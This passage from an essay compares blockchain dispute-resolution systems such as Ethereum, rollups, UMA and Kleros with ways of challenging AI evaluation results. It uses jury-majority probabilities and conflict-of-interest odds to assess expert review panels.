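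A larger jury helps only if most jurors tend to be right. If each juror independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. If a misleading transcript lowers each juror's chance to 40%, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. The rate at which appeals overturn verdicts wouldn't show which situation applies, since a reversal means only that the larger jury disagreed with the smaller one. Somebody would need to check both juries' verdicts on cases with known answers.

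### How AI evaluation compares

The blockchain systems correspond to different parts of an AI evaluation:

| System | Can anyone prove the fault? | Who can check? | Money at stake | Can those who decide have an interest? | Closest AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Yes, from signatures | Anyone | Typically 32 ETH per validator | No, fixed rules decide | Two signed scores for one run |
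| EigenLayer | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Whatever operators pledge | Depends on the service | An exact rerun gives a different output |
| Rollups | Yes, by recomputing | Anyone with the software, if the rollup is open | Over $30 billion across three rollups | No, a program decides | A scoring program gives a different total |
| UMA | Only if the question is clear | Anyone with access to the evidence | A typical bond of $750, for markets worth up to hundreds of millions | Yes | Whether a shortcut counts as cheating |
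| Kleros | Depends on the case | The parties and the jurors | Jurors' stakes and the sum in dispute | Yes, but a random draw limits it | Which harness gives the fairer score |

People who challenge an AI evaluation rarely have as much access to the evidence as rollup checkers and Polymarket traders do. Conflicts of interest may also be more common. If one qualified expert in five has a tie to the developer or a rival, a randomly drawn panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one. But a registry could require its experts to give their names, declare their ties and stand aside, whereas UMA's voters are mostly anonymous and may vote on their own bets.
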